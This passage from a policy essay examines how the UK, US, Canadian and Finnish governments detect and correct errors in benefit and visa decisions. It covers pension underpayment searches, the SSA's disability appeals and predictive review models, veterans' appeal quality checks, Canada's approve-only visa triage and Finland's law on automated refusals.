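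The search, the fifth LEAP exercise in about three years, began on 11 January 2021. Staff reviewed the cases at risk, with a separate check for each possible cause of underpayment. By the end of February 2022 they had made about 59,000 checks and found 14,239 underpayments, according to DWP's progress report *State Pension underpayments*. Which?'s *Underpaid state pensioners receive £571m in repayments* reports that the department originally planned to finish by the end of 2023. It completed the married and over-80 groups that December but did not complete the widowed group until March 2025. DWP's final figures are below, with percentages calculated from them.

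| Group | Cases reviewed | Underpayments found | Average arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 321,439 | 47,004 (15%) | £5,553 |
| Widowed | 465,316 | 50,261 (11%) | £11,725 |
| Over 80 | 90,753 | 33,683 (37%) | £2,203 |

The department made nearly 878,000 checks and found 130,948 underpayments, worth £804.7 million in total. The proportion of checks that found an underpayment fell over time. In the over-80 group, it was 60% in the first year and 37% by the end, which suggests that staff checked the most likely cases first.

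In 2021 the department expected to find around 134,000 underpaid pensioners and owe them £1,034 million. It later raised this estimate to as many as 237,000 people and £1.46 billion, according to Which?'s *State pension underpayments hit £670m*. The final count of pensioners was close to the first estimate, but the sum was more than a fifth lower.

The department's four-year search was a clear improvement on leaving each pensioner to ask, but it came too late for some. The total includes people who had died and for whom the department could not identify an estate to pay, as well as cases in which overpayment of another benefit cancelled out the arrears. A weekly shortfall in a pension can be more serious and harder to reverse than it looks, because paying a pensioner's heirs does not make up for the years she lived on too little.

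The pension errors had a common cause, but some caseworkers did act on their reminders, so not every file of a given kind was affected and staff had to review cases one by one. Errors from a fixed-rule program that makes the same mistake every time should be easier to correct, since the agency could fix the rule and rerun the program on the stored files. To do this, it would need to have kept the original inputs and a record of which version of the program decided each case.

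Missing data make bulk correction much harder. A separate correction exercise concerned people, mostly mothers, whose records lacked credits for years they had spent at home with children. Officials could not tell from the pension records alone who had qualified, so they wrote to people who might have lost out and invited them to apply. DWP had estimated that about 194,000 people could receive corrections and had set aside £1.1 billion. Financial Reporter's *Government failing to reach ‘vast majority’ of mothers suffering from state pension underpayments* reports that the exercise had found only 12,379 cases with arrears, worth £104 million. The former pensions minister Steve Webb called the effort a failure so far. The original estimate may have been too high, but like reconsideration, an exercise that relies on applications gives nothing to people who don't respond.

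### When a test case limits the arrears

Even when the department can find everyone affected by a mistake, it may not owe them all full arrears. Section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, also in *Part I Decisions and Appeals*, applies when the Upper Tribunal or a higher court holds that a benefit decision was wrong in law. The claimant who brought this test case receives what the ruling gives her. For other claimants whose cases the department decides or reopens afterwards, the ruling generally applies only from the date it was made. The department must treat the period before then as if its mistaken reading of the law had been correct.

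Suppose the department misreads a regulation and underpays 10,000 people by £20 a week. Five years later, one of them wins a test case. She can recover about £5,200, and all 10,000 receive the right amount from then on. But under section 27, the department does not have to pay the other 9,999 their arrears, which total about £52 million.

A recent example involves the top-up that protects some people who move from older benefits to Universal Credit. The top-up shrinks when other parts of the award grow. On 29 January 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the department had reduced it too much for certain carers who became entitled to an extra amount for ill health. *Erosion*, guidance from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, warns that section 27 may prevent other carers from benefiting for periods before that date. The mistake was in a formula, so it affected people in the same position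 in the same way, but their arrears can depend on whether they went to the tribunal.

The arguments for the rule concern money and finality. A court may interpret an old regulation in a way nobody expected, and without the rule the government could owe large sums for years in which its officials had applied the law in good faith. It would also have to reopen old decisions, some with incomplete records, and divert staff from current claims. Supporters also argue that people who accepted their decisions at the time have lost only an entitlement they did not know they had.

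That last point is also the main objection to the rule. Claimants often accept a decision because an official has told them it is correct, and under the rule they lose arrears because they believed it. The rule also rewards the department for delay, because it need not pay arrears for the months before a test case succeeds. A careful adviser might therefore tell clients to challenge doubtful decisions early, even if they would rather wait for someone else's case. CPAG's *When a ‘test case’ is pending* explains that if a test case is already under way, the department can postpone a decision or decide as if the claimant's side had lost. If that side then wins, the department must revise the decision.

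The limit does not cover every legal mistake. In the State Pension exercise, the department knew the rules but failed to apply them, which counts as official error and allows it to correct the award from the start. Whether the limit applied was disputed after the department moved people from an older incapacity benefit to Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), often without checking whether they also qualified for the part of ESA that depends on income. *ESA arrears*, by the charity CPAG, describes how the department first refused to pay for any period before 21 October 2014, the date of an Upper Tribunal ruling called *LH*. The government said that only *LH* had revealed the mistake, but CPAG noted that this contradicted common experience before 2014.

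The government gave up that position in *Smith v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2018), an Upper Tribunal case that ended by agreement. It accepted that the department had known before *LH* that ESA was one benefit with two elements, and that it had a duty to consider both. The failure was therefore official error, and section 27 did not limit the arrears.

If a program made the decisions, the same distinction would depend on what its programmers had been told. If they had faithfully coded the department's misreading of a statute, a later test case might correct everyone's future payments but leave most people without arrears. If the department had read the statute correctly but the code did not follow it, the mistake would look much more like official error. Claimants could prove which had happened only if the department had kept the legal instructions for each version of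 the code and could be made to disclose them.

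## Model-based sorting and sampled review in US disability and veterans' claims

The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the two main federal disability benefits in the United States. Like Britain's DWP, it requires refused claimants to ask for reconsideration before a hearing. It must also check at least half of its examiners' awards before paying them, to find errors that claimants would not report. It uses a statistical model to choose which awards to check.

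### From the state examiner to the Appeals Council

Disability Insurance pays disabled people who have worked long enough to be insured, and Supplemental Security Income pays disabled people with very little money. To qualify for either, an adult must be unable to do substantial paid work because of a medical condition that is likely to be fatal or to last at least 12 months. An examiner in a state agency makes the first decision on behalf of the Social Security Administration (SSA). A refused claimant has 60 days to ask for reconsideration by a different examiner in the same agency. A claimant who is refused again can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for SSA but has considerable independence, then appeal to SSA's Appeals Council and finally to the federal courts.

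State examiners award benefits on a little over a third of initial claims. At reconsideration, they awarded benefits on 84,866 of about 702,000 claims (12%) in 2015, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Reconsideration Level of Appeal* (2020). Judges' award rate rose from 45% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, while the rates at the two lower steps stayed fairly steady, according to *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), a bulletin from NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives. The Appeals Council rarely awards benefits itself. More often it remands a case, sending it back to a judge for a new decision.

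### What changes before the hearing

Judges and examiners do not decide the same cases on the same evidence, so the gap between the judges' 51% and the examiners' 12% does not by itself show that the examiners' rate is too low. The SSA Office of the Inspector General studied a random sample of 100 people who succeeded at reconsideration in 2015. In 63 cases, the main reason was medical evidence that arrived after the first refusal. Nine claimants had moved into an older age group, eight now met the 12-month requirement, and five had supplied information missing from their original claims. In only 13 cases did the second examiner take a different view of the original evidence. The other two claimants had already won and were disputing the date their disability began.

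Age matters because SSA's rules assume that older people find it harder to move to a new kind of work. An examiner denied benefits to a 54-year-old man in Illinois with heart disease and back pain because he could adjust to another job. A second examiner approved his claim after he had turned 55 and entered the "advanced age" group. Both decisions may have been correct when made. A hearing comes much later than a reconsideration, which gives claimants more time to grow older, become sicker and collect evidence. Claimants with stronger cases may also be more likely to persist, as in Britain.

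The outcome of a claim can also depend on the judge. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, cite two judges in one hearing office who handled claims from the same population. One awarded benefits in 89% of cases and the other in 19%. At least one probably decided many cases wrongly, but the rates alone don't show which.

An agency that reconsidered a machine's refusals would therefore need to record why it changed any of them. A different answer on the same evidence suggests a fault in the first decision, but a change based on new evidence usually doesn't, unless many files lack the same kind of document because the program never asks for it.

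### Ten states without reconsideration

In October 1999, as a test, SSA stopped offering reconsideration in ten states, including New York, Pennsylvania and part of California, so claimants refused there appealed directly to a judge. The Federal Register notice (1999) estimated that the test would cover about 20% of applicants nationally. Kenneth Apfel, then SSA's head, told Congress that he wanted to abolish reconsideration and spend the savings on better first decisions.

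SSA restored reconsideration instead. A notice in the Federal Register (2018) announced that the first five states would get it back in January 2019. Alaska, the last state, followed in March 2020. All appeals against initial refusals now go to reconsideration, according to SSA's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026).

SSA told its Inspector General that it had no information documenting the results of the test, which lasted two decades and could have settled whether the step was worthwhile. The test had originally also let some examiners decide claims without a doctor's signature and offered claimants an interview before a refusal. SSA later dropped both changes, leaving only a comparison between states with the step and states without it, and those states may have differed in other ways.

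The best figures on delay come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Among people whom judges awarded benefits in the 2018 financial year, those in states with reconsideration had waited an average of 924 days since applying, compared with 845 days elsewhere. The 79-day difference is imprecise because the second average covers only 77 people, whose waits ranged from 300 to 1,792 days. But people who won at reconsideration in 2015 had waited only 310 days, 535 fewer than the average for those who won at a hearing in the states without reconsideration, though part of that gap arose because hearings became slower between 2015 and 2018.

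A rough calculation suggests that reconsideration reduced the total time successful claimants spent waiting. If each of the 84,866 people who won at reconsideration saved 535 days, they saved about 45 million days in total. Taking 115 days off each person's saving, to allow for the slower hearings, reduces this to about 36 million. Some 228,000 of those refused at reconsideration in 2015 later won before a judge, and an extra 79 days each adds up to about 18 million days, leaving a net saving of about 18 million. But the calculation assumes that everyone who won at reconsideration would otherwise have gone to a hearing and won there.

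It also leaves out people who gave up. The Inspector General estimated that 86,400 of the people refused at reconsideration in 2015 neither appealed nor made a new claim. One was a man in Minnesota who reported an irregular heart rhythm, anxiety and psychotic episodes. He sent no new evidence and received his second refusal 475 days after applying. Nobody knows how many of the 86,400 would have won before a judge. About 55% of those who did continue eventually received benefits.

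SSA put the administrative cost of a hearing at $3,600 and of a reconsideration at $900, so reconsideration pays for itself if it prevents at least one hearing for every four cases. In 2015 about 35% of reconsiderations ended without a hearing, because the claimant either won or did not appeal to a judge. The administrative saving disappears if more than about 10% of claimants would have stopped after the first refusal anyway.

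SSA's larger forecast was that restoring the step would save $3.9 billion in benefit payments over ten years. The Inspector General did not check this estimate. It projects small extra costs in the first two years, followed by savings that rise to $851 million in the tenth, probably because some people would receive benefits earlier but fewer would receive them in the end. The forecast doesn't show whether the people who drop out were entitled to benefits, so it can't establish whether the savings are a gain.

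The evidence on awards also supports reconsideration only weakly. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found in 2013 that judges awarded benefits in 48% of cases in the ten states without reconsideration and 51% elsewhere. Excluding dismissed cases, the rates were 58% and 59%. Reconsideration therefore seemed to make little difference to the mix of cases that judges received, and the Conference advised SSA to hesitate before restoring it. In *Dubin Statement for the Record*, Dubin, a law professor who represents claimants, proposed abolishing reconsideration in every state and spending the money on the other steps.

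SSA also argued that the whole country should have the same procedure. The Social Security Advisory Board replied in *Examination of Social Security's Reinstatement of Reconsideration* (2020) that a uniform procedure does not address differences in how states run their disability agencies. If one state's examiners misunderstood a rule, a second examiner in the same agency might well misunderstand it too.

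### Quick Disability Determinations

SSA uses one of its predictive models to triage new electronic applications before anyone has decided the claim. The model scores each application to find people who very probably qualify and whose medical evidence should be easy to obtain. SSA introduced this process, called Quick Disability Determinations, in New England in 2006 and then extended it nationwide.

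A high score moves the claim to an experienced examiner for fast handling, but the examiner decides it. If the examiner cannot make a fully favourable decision, the claim returns to the ordinary procedure. The model therefore cannot deny a claim, and a mistaken high score wastes little more than an examiner's time.

A mistaken low score delays a claim, which can matter a great deal to somebody who is dying. If the model does not recognise the usual description of a rare cancer, everyone with that cancer will join the ordinary queue, and most of them will eventually receive the benefit. Because these awards involve no refusal, no reviewer will reverse one, and claimants are unlikely to know that the model scored them too low. To find the fault, SSA would have to look through awards from the ordinary queue for claims that were obvious from the start and check whether they had a diagnosis in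 common.

### Checking awards before payment

The second model is a statistical one that SSA uses to rank disability awards by their probability of error. Under section 221(c) of the Social Security Act, SSA must review at least half of state agencies' Disability Insurance awards before paying them. As far as feasible, it must choose the awards most likely to be incorrect. A similar rule applies to adults who receive Supplemental Security Income. Federal reviewers read the selected files and, if they find a mistake, return the case to the state agency for correction.

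The review can catch awards that are too generous, which claimants in the US, like those in Britain, have little reason to report. Reviewing an award before payment also spares the claimant from being asked later to repay money they have already spent.

But awards chosen by a model are a poor guide to examiners' overall error rate, because the model is built to pick suspicious cases. It was also trained on errors that reviewers had already found, so it may give a low score to a case with a new kind of error. A random sample avoids both problems, but reviewers then spend much of their time on sound decisions. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers randomly sample every type of case but take more from the types they suspect. SSA's regional offices also draw random samples of cases at various stages before decisions are final.

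Checking awards more heavily than refusals may also give examiners a reason to refuse doubtful claims, since federal staff will probably reread an award but will usually not read a refusal unless the claimant objects. SSA faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when its "Bellmon Review" examined the decisions of judges who awarded benefits unusually often. Judges sued, and in 1984 a federal court criticised the agency's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". The political reaction helped to end the programme. Today the Appeals Council selects judges' decisions at random or by the issues they raise, regardless of who made them. It has 60 days after a decision to act before payment starts.

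### Randomly chosen drafts at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears disputes about veterans' benefits, mostly disability compensation. Its judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year. From 1998, a team of staff lawyers reviewed a sample of draft decisions before the Board issued them. When the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft.

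Because the Board chose the drafts at random, researchers could measure whether the review worked. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, of which the review team had checked between 5% and 10%. Veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at about the same rate, and the court above the Board sent both back about equally often. With so many cases, the study would have detected a useful effect.

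The explanation, found in the Board's own records, was that the team had two conflicting jobs. It was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy score that the Board reported to Congress, and recording more errors lowered that score. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the team counted errors so leniently that the Board could report accuracy of 91 to 95% for more than a decade. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. That figure covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the Board's overall error rate, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict review.

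The score may also explain why the corrections had so little effect. If the team passed 91 to 95% of drafts, it could have asked judges to correct only 50 to 90 of every 1,000 it read. David Ames, who co-wrote the study and had previously run the office responsible for the review, recalled a growing suspicion that its work "was not benefiting veterans".

The experiment compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, so it could not detect any improvement that spread to both. A judge who received a useful memorandum might have written later decisions more carefully, whether or not the team reviewed them. The result shows how a sample can mislead when the agency that receives the score also sets the standard, but it does not show that random samples are useless for measuring errors. The same could happen if an agency audited its own program and used the result to defend it.

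In their 2021 report, Ho and colleagues note that errors were about as common in the veterans' decisions nobody appealed as in the Board's decisions overall, so for the Board, at least, the lack of an appeal was not a sign that a decision was accurate.

The Board still reviews a random sample of drafts each month and tracks what the court does with its decisions. But in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Board had not fully examined why its most common errors occurred, and recommended that it do so. Otherwise, the Board could keep correcting individual drafts without fixing the cause of the errors.

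### How the Appeals Council coded its errors

SSA's Appeals Council once had the same weakness. By the early 2000s, the agency had learned that the Council kept returning cases to judges for nearly the same reasons, and that the returns had done little to change how judges decided.

The Council then began to record its reasons in a standard form. As Ho and colleagues describe, staff mapped the issues that a judge must consider in about 2,000 types of decision. They collected the reasons for remands and identified 156 types of error, which fell into ten groups that followed the sequence of questions SSA uses to decide whether someone is disabled. Each type received a number, so staff could enter the reason for a remand as data and count it.

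Suppose 40 of these codes concern judges who gave no proper reason for rejecting a doctor's opinion. If 35 come from one hearing office, that office may need training. If the 40 are spread across the country, the rule itself may be unclear. SSA displayed the counts by office and judge in coloured tables called heat maps, which it used to choose training topics and clarify ambiguous policies. When the data suggested that a judge was struggling, Council staff could examine more of that judge's decisions.

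The Board of Veterans' Appeals has used a similar method at least once. It noticed that the court returned an unusually high share of decisions citing one precedent. It studied those decisions together and issued training on how to apply the precedent.

Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, propose that federal judges, besides deciding the case in front of them, use data from disability appeals to find recurring problems in an agency. The agency would still have to act on what the judges found.

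The coding system comes closest so far to linking individual review with bulk correction. Its main limitation is that its data come from returned cases, largely those of people who lost and appealed, so the counts can miss errors that discourage appeals or favour claimants. The Council's random samples help to cover that gap. There is also little independent evidence that the system reduced errors. Gerald Ray, one of the 2021 report's three authors, was a senior official in SSA's appeals operation. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), an essay by the same authors in The Regulatory Review, credits one of them with leading extensive quality work at SSA.

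Once SSA finds the cause of a mistake, training judges changes only their future decisions. The agency would need a separate search, like Britain's for underpaid pensioners, to reopen old refusals that contained the same mistake.

### Software that reads draft decisions

SSA has turned some of this knowledge into software called Insight, which checks a judge's draft for more than 30 possible problems. Some checks are simple, such as whether a cited regulation exists. Others use machine learning to find contradictions, such as finding that a woman can work as a cashier after stating earlier that she cannot stand for long enough to do so. Decision writers can use Insight before the decision goes to the claimant, and Appeals Council staff can use it later, with a person deciding whether each warning is justified.

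Insight can check a decision that nobody would have appealed, including an award. According to Ho and colleagues, it read only the text of the draft decision, not the medical file, so it could catch a decision that contradicted itself but not a consistent one that ignored a hospital letter. SSA found that processing became faster and errors fell where staff used Insight. The tool may not have caused these improvements, since staff who chose to use it may already have been more careful. In 2019 SSA's Inspector General recommended that the agency develop proper measures of Insight's effect.

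Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Evaluation as Due Process* that evaluation has not kept up with the use of AI in public benefits. They mainly study state unemployment and food benefits, where one state claimed that its system had "taught itself" all the eligibility rules and cleared a large backlog in a month. They argue that constitutional due process requires an agency to measure whether a machine or a person is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit, and that a few lawsuits cannot do this for a system that decides claims so quickly. They also criticise the Trump administration for combining mass redundancies in federal agencies with the rapid deployment of untested AI.

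Their argument would apply equally to SSA and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), although the evidence from VA so far concerns speed more than AI. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the department made inaccurate decisions as it hurried through claims. The number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a veteran asks for a second look before going to the Board, had doubled since President Trump took office in January 2025. More mistakes could explain the increase, but so could more decisions or slower reviewers. To tell which, VA would have to publish how many decisions it made, how many reviews it completed and why reviewers changed decisions.

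## Canadian visa triage: the machine may approve, an officer must refuse

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software that can approve part of a visitor visa application but cannot refuse one. If the software doesn't approve an application, an officer decides it. The American model that picks out strong disability claims for fast handling also cannot deny a claim, but the Canadian software has more power because it decides one of the legal questions itself.

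### From a pilot to every overseas application

IRCC first piloted triage in 2018 on online applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, counts three triage systems in operation by 2020, including one each for online applications from China and India. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced it was extending triage to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. It said that only an officer could refuse an application and that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications".

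The department has since applied the same idea elsewhere. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine systems that automatically approve at least part of an application, including those for spouses, refugee sponsors and work permits. In most of them, an officer still makes the final decision. The exceptions are the electronic travel authorisation (a light check for travellers who don't need a visa) and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians, where software can complete some approvals alone.

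Those two systems run on fixed rules that officers wrote. The visitor visa system combines officers' rules with "advanced analytics", which Nalbandian describes as machine learning, so its rules partly reflect patterns in earlier cases. IRCC's list does not include the number of applications each system handles, so it does not show what share of visitors the software approves.

### Two sisters apply

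Suppose two sisters in Manila want to visit their brother in Toronto for a month. The older one visited Canada on a visa six years ago, and the younger one has never applied for one. Each must be eligible, which mainly means showing that she will leave when her permitted stay ends. She must also be admissible, meaning that nothing, such as a serious criminal record, bars her from the country.

The system first looks for routine applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, gives the example of certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. If an applicant meets the rules, the system approves their eligibility. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The officer can tell that the system approved eligibility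 because only admissibility is left to assess.

If the younger sister does not meet the rules, the system makes no decision but sorts her application by complexity and assigns it to an officer. The officer assesses both conditions and can approve or refuse her. A government answer to Parliament in June 2023, published on openparliament.ca, describes the same two routes. It is unclear from IRCC's list of tools whether the officer sees a complexity label on the file. Even without a label, an officer who receives only complicated files could guess why the system sent them.

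The officer may read the applicant's details in Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the department's case system. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports IRCC's position that Chinook contains no decision-making algorithm and makes no recommendations. Chinook is separate from the triage system, although people often discuss the two together.

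### How a questionnaire produces an impact level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, sets rules for federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions. It applies even when the software only assists an officer who makes the final decision, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat supports the committee of ministers that oversees government management.

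A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system. In the version in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, including up to 55 for questions about the data and up to 52 for questions about the decision's impact. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department will manage the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points may reduce its risk score by 15%. The final risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

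The reduction can change what the law requires. Suppose a system scores 95 points for risk, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. If the department scores 62 points for managing the risks, the 95 falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that knows little about its data could therefore score lower than one that has investigated and found problems.

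The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* says the changes strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The table uses the Secretariat's consultation draft for that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and the final wording may differ in places.

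| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | High, difficult to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Public account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
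| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert | At least one outside expert | At least two experts |
| Recourse | Information about ways to challenge the decision | Same | Same | Same |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also places the main dividing line for human involvement between Levels II and III. Recourse doesn't depend on the level. The 2023 text required departments to provide any "applicable" options for challenging a decision, and the draft added that these should be timely, effective and easy to access. Neither version creates a right of appeal where the law gives none.

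The draft also added a requirement that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use those records to find and correct problems. However, it did not specifically require them to reopen earlier decisions that those problems had affected.

### Why visa triage is at Level II

IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, puts the visitor visa system at Level II. The department published its assessment of the system on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the system's expansion to all overseas applications.

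Level II covers moderate effects that are likely to be short-term and reversible. That level seems reasonable for a system that only approves, since an officer still decides the applications it doesn't approve, and a refused visitor can apply again. But whether a visa decision is reversible depends on the reason for the trip. The younger sister can put off seeing Niagara Falls until next year, but if she wants to attend her brother's wedding, a visa that arrives a month late is of little use.

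Because the system is at Level II, the Directive would let it decide applications without direct human involvement, so IRCC's promise that only officers refuse applications goes further than the Directive requires. To let the software refuse some applications, the department would have to update the assessment, but the new score might still fall within Level II.

The peer review is less reassuring. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) includes a review that the National Research Council, a federal research body, prepared in 2018, before the Directive existed. IRCC acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the Directive. The review also dates from the year of the first pilot, so it cannot have examined how the system performed after IRCC extended it to every country.

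### What the one-sided design protects

The case for letting a machine approve but not refuse is that a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, while a wrongful approval mainly affects the public, as with the Australian fee waiver. An official may still catch a wrongful approval at the border or at the next application. Finnish law similarly exempts approvals from its requirement of human reconsideration. The Canadian design also ensures that a person decides every refusal, and it saves officers time on routine files that they can spend on the others.

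Some wrongful approvals will still go unnoticed. Suppose the older sister has lost her job and sold her house since her first visit, and now plans to stay in Canada. A rule that relies heavily on her previous visa might treat her application as routine. She has no reason to complain, and the officer who receives her file has to check only her admissibility.

The effect on applicants the system does not approve is harder to judge. Imagine 1,000 applications, of which 300 deserve refusal. If the system correctly approves the eligibility of 400 people, officers assess the other 600, and the share that deserve refusal rises from 30% to 50%. Officers who see a higher share of bad applications may start to expect them. If this leads them to wrongly refuse 5% of the 300 good applicants who remain, 15 people will be denied visas even though the software refuses nobody. This is a guess about officers'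 behaviour, but IRCC could test it by comparing their refusal rates for similar files before and after the expansion.

Those applicants may also wait longer than people the system approves, though not necessarily longer than before. If officers save ten minutes on each of the 400 routine files, they gain about 67 hours for the other files. Whether the younger sister benefits depends on whether the department spends those hours on complex applications or cuts staff.

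The system can also repeat the habits of earlier officers. Having held a visa in the past ten years counts in an applicant's favour, but an officer had to approve that visa. If officers once refused people from a particular region too readily, fewer applicants from that region will now have the visa that makes an application routine. Rules learned from old decisions could pass on the same bias less visibly, for example through an occupation that is common there. Officers would still decide each case, but people whom earlier officers treated unfairly would be less likely to get the quick route.

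As with the American disability model, a fault can delay people without causing any refusals. Suppose the software cannot match an earlier visa to a woman who has changed her surname, so her application waits for an officer, who notices the old visa and approves her. The officer hasn't overridden the software, because it never decided against her. A log of complaints and overrides could stay empty even if this happened to thousands of women.

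### Testing approvals without showing the result

The Directive requires departments to test a system for bias before they use it and to monitor its results on a schedule, but lets them choose the method. For an approve-only system, a good method would be to withhold approval from a random sample of the files that the software was ready to approve and give them to officers for a full decision, without telling them the software's result, to avoid automation bias.

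IRCC's list of tools doesn't show whether officers do this for visitor visas, or how often they disagree with the software. Two officers may also disagree about the same applicant, so the department should give some files to a second officer as well and compare the two rates of disagreement. If officers disagree with each other in 5% of routine files and with the software in 5%, the software is probably no less reliable than they are. If they disagree with the software in 12%, somebody should look at what those files have in common.

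A random sample can still miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose a rule wrongly approves 200 people among 100,000. A blind sample of 1,000 files would include about two of them on average, with roughly a one in seven chance of including none. Reviewers would hardly notice two disagreements among the ordinary ones. The department would do better to sample more heavily from applicants affected by a new or unusual rule, as Ho and colleagues recommended for American benefits.

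### After an officer refuses

If an officer refuses the younger sister, she has no general statutory right of appeal. She can informally ask IRCC to reconsider, but an officer has discretion over whether to reopen the file. She can also submit a new application with better evidence, or ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review of whether the refusal was reasonable and the procedure fair.

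These remedies are weaker than those of a British benefit claimant. For many refused visitors, the most practical choice is probably a new application, which lets them supply a missing document or improve a poor explanation. But the new application also goes through triage, and a faulty rule that excluded the applicant from automatic approval the first time will do so again.

None of the three remedies is likely to reveal such a rule. A reconsidering officer looks at the reasons for the refusal, which need not mention how the file reached the first officer. An officer who receives a new application has no need to investigate the old decision. A judge could in principle consider the software, but the recent cases on Chinook show how difficult it is to raise the issue.

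### *Dhaliwal* and the limits of judicial review

In July 2025 the Federal Court (2025) decided the case of Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal, who had applied for a permit to work in Canada, where his wife and daughter already lived. An officer refused him in a short paragraph, partly because he lacked significant family ties outside Canada. Dhaliwal argued that the use of Chinook had infringed his right to be heard, because the refusal contained no analysis of his evidence.

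Justice Grant described the reasons as brief and "rather boilerplate" but dismissed the case. He held that, whatever software the officer used, a failure to consider evidence mainly concerns whether the decision was reasonable, not whether the procedure was fair. More importantly, the officer had little evidence to overlook. Dhaliwal told the court about his father and sister in India, but he had not mentioned them in his application and apparently had not submitted the form that asks about close relatives.

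The Federal Court reached a different result in *Mehrara* (2024), finding the refusals of a study permit and an associated visitor visa unreasonable, though it found no unfairness in the use of Chinook. According to Karas and Asadi, the officer had doubted the applicant's study and career plan without properly addressing her detailed evidence for it. Justice Battista also cautioned that routinely deleting the material such a tool produces may not be good practice. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up how much the judgment entitles applicants to know about the software as "not much at all".

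Applicants therefore have to connect the software to a specific error in their own case. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) points out that they often lack the information to do so. This would be even harder with the triage system, because the younger sister would have to show that the sorting changed the officer's decision, even though the officer may not know how the system sorted her file.

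Judicial review of one refusal also cannot show how common a problem is. The stock sentences in Dhaliwal's refusal were defensible because he had supplied so little evidence, but an officer could send the same sentences to someone who had supplied a lot. IRCC could search its records for refusals with identical wording, have officers compare a sample with the evidence in each file, and reopen the rest if the sample showed that officers had ignored evidence.

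## Finland's law: no automated refusal without free human reconsideration

Finnish authorities may let a program refuse an application, which Canada's visa software cannot do, but the applicant must be able to have an official reconsider the refusal free of charge. These rules come from two amendments that took effect on 1 May 2023. The amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act covers when a program may decide and what the person affected can demand. The amendment to the Information Management Act covers what the authority must write down, check and repair. The Finnish Government proposed both in *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, to give automated decisions the national legal basis that EU data protection law requires. Many systems were already running, so the law gave them 18 months to comply.

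### What a program may decide

Section 53e of *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), Finlex's official Swedish text of the first amendment, defines a decision as automated if it ends a case without a person examining and approving it. An authority may automate a decision if the case needs no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. For example, an official might judge whether an illness excused a late form and leave the program to calculate the payment.

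Cases can count as needing no judgement even when the law leaves plenty of room for interpretation. In October 2024 the KEHA Centre, a state agency that supports Finland's employment services, approved software that issues statements about jobseekers at the start and end of a job search. Its published decision, *Automated decision-making* (2024), draws on the government's notes to the bill to explain which cases qualify. A case qualifies if the law and the facts allow only one answer, or if it has certain features and the authority always decides such cases in the same way.

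An authority can therefore turn its officers' settled practice into code. This treats people consistently, but the practice may rest on a misreading of the law. An officer deciding cases may eventually question the practice, but a program will keep applying it until somebody complains or checks.

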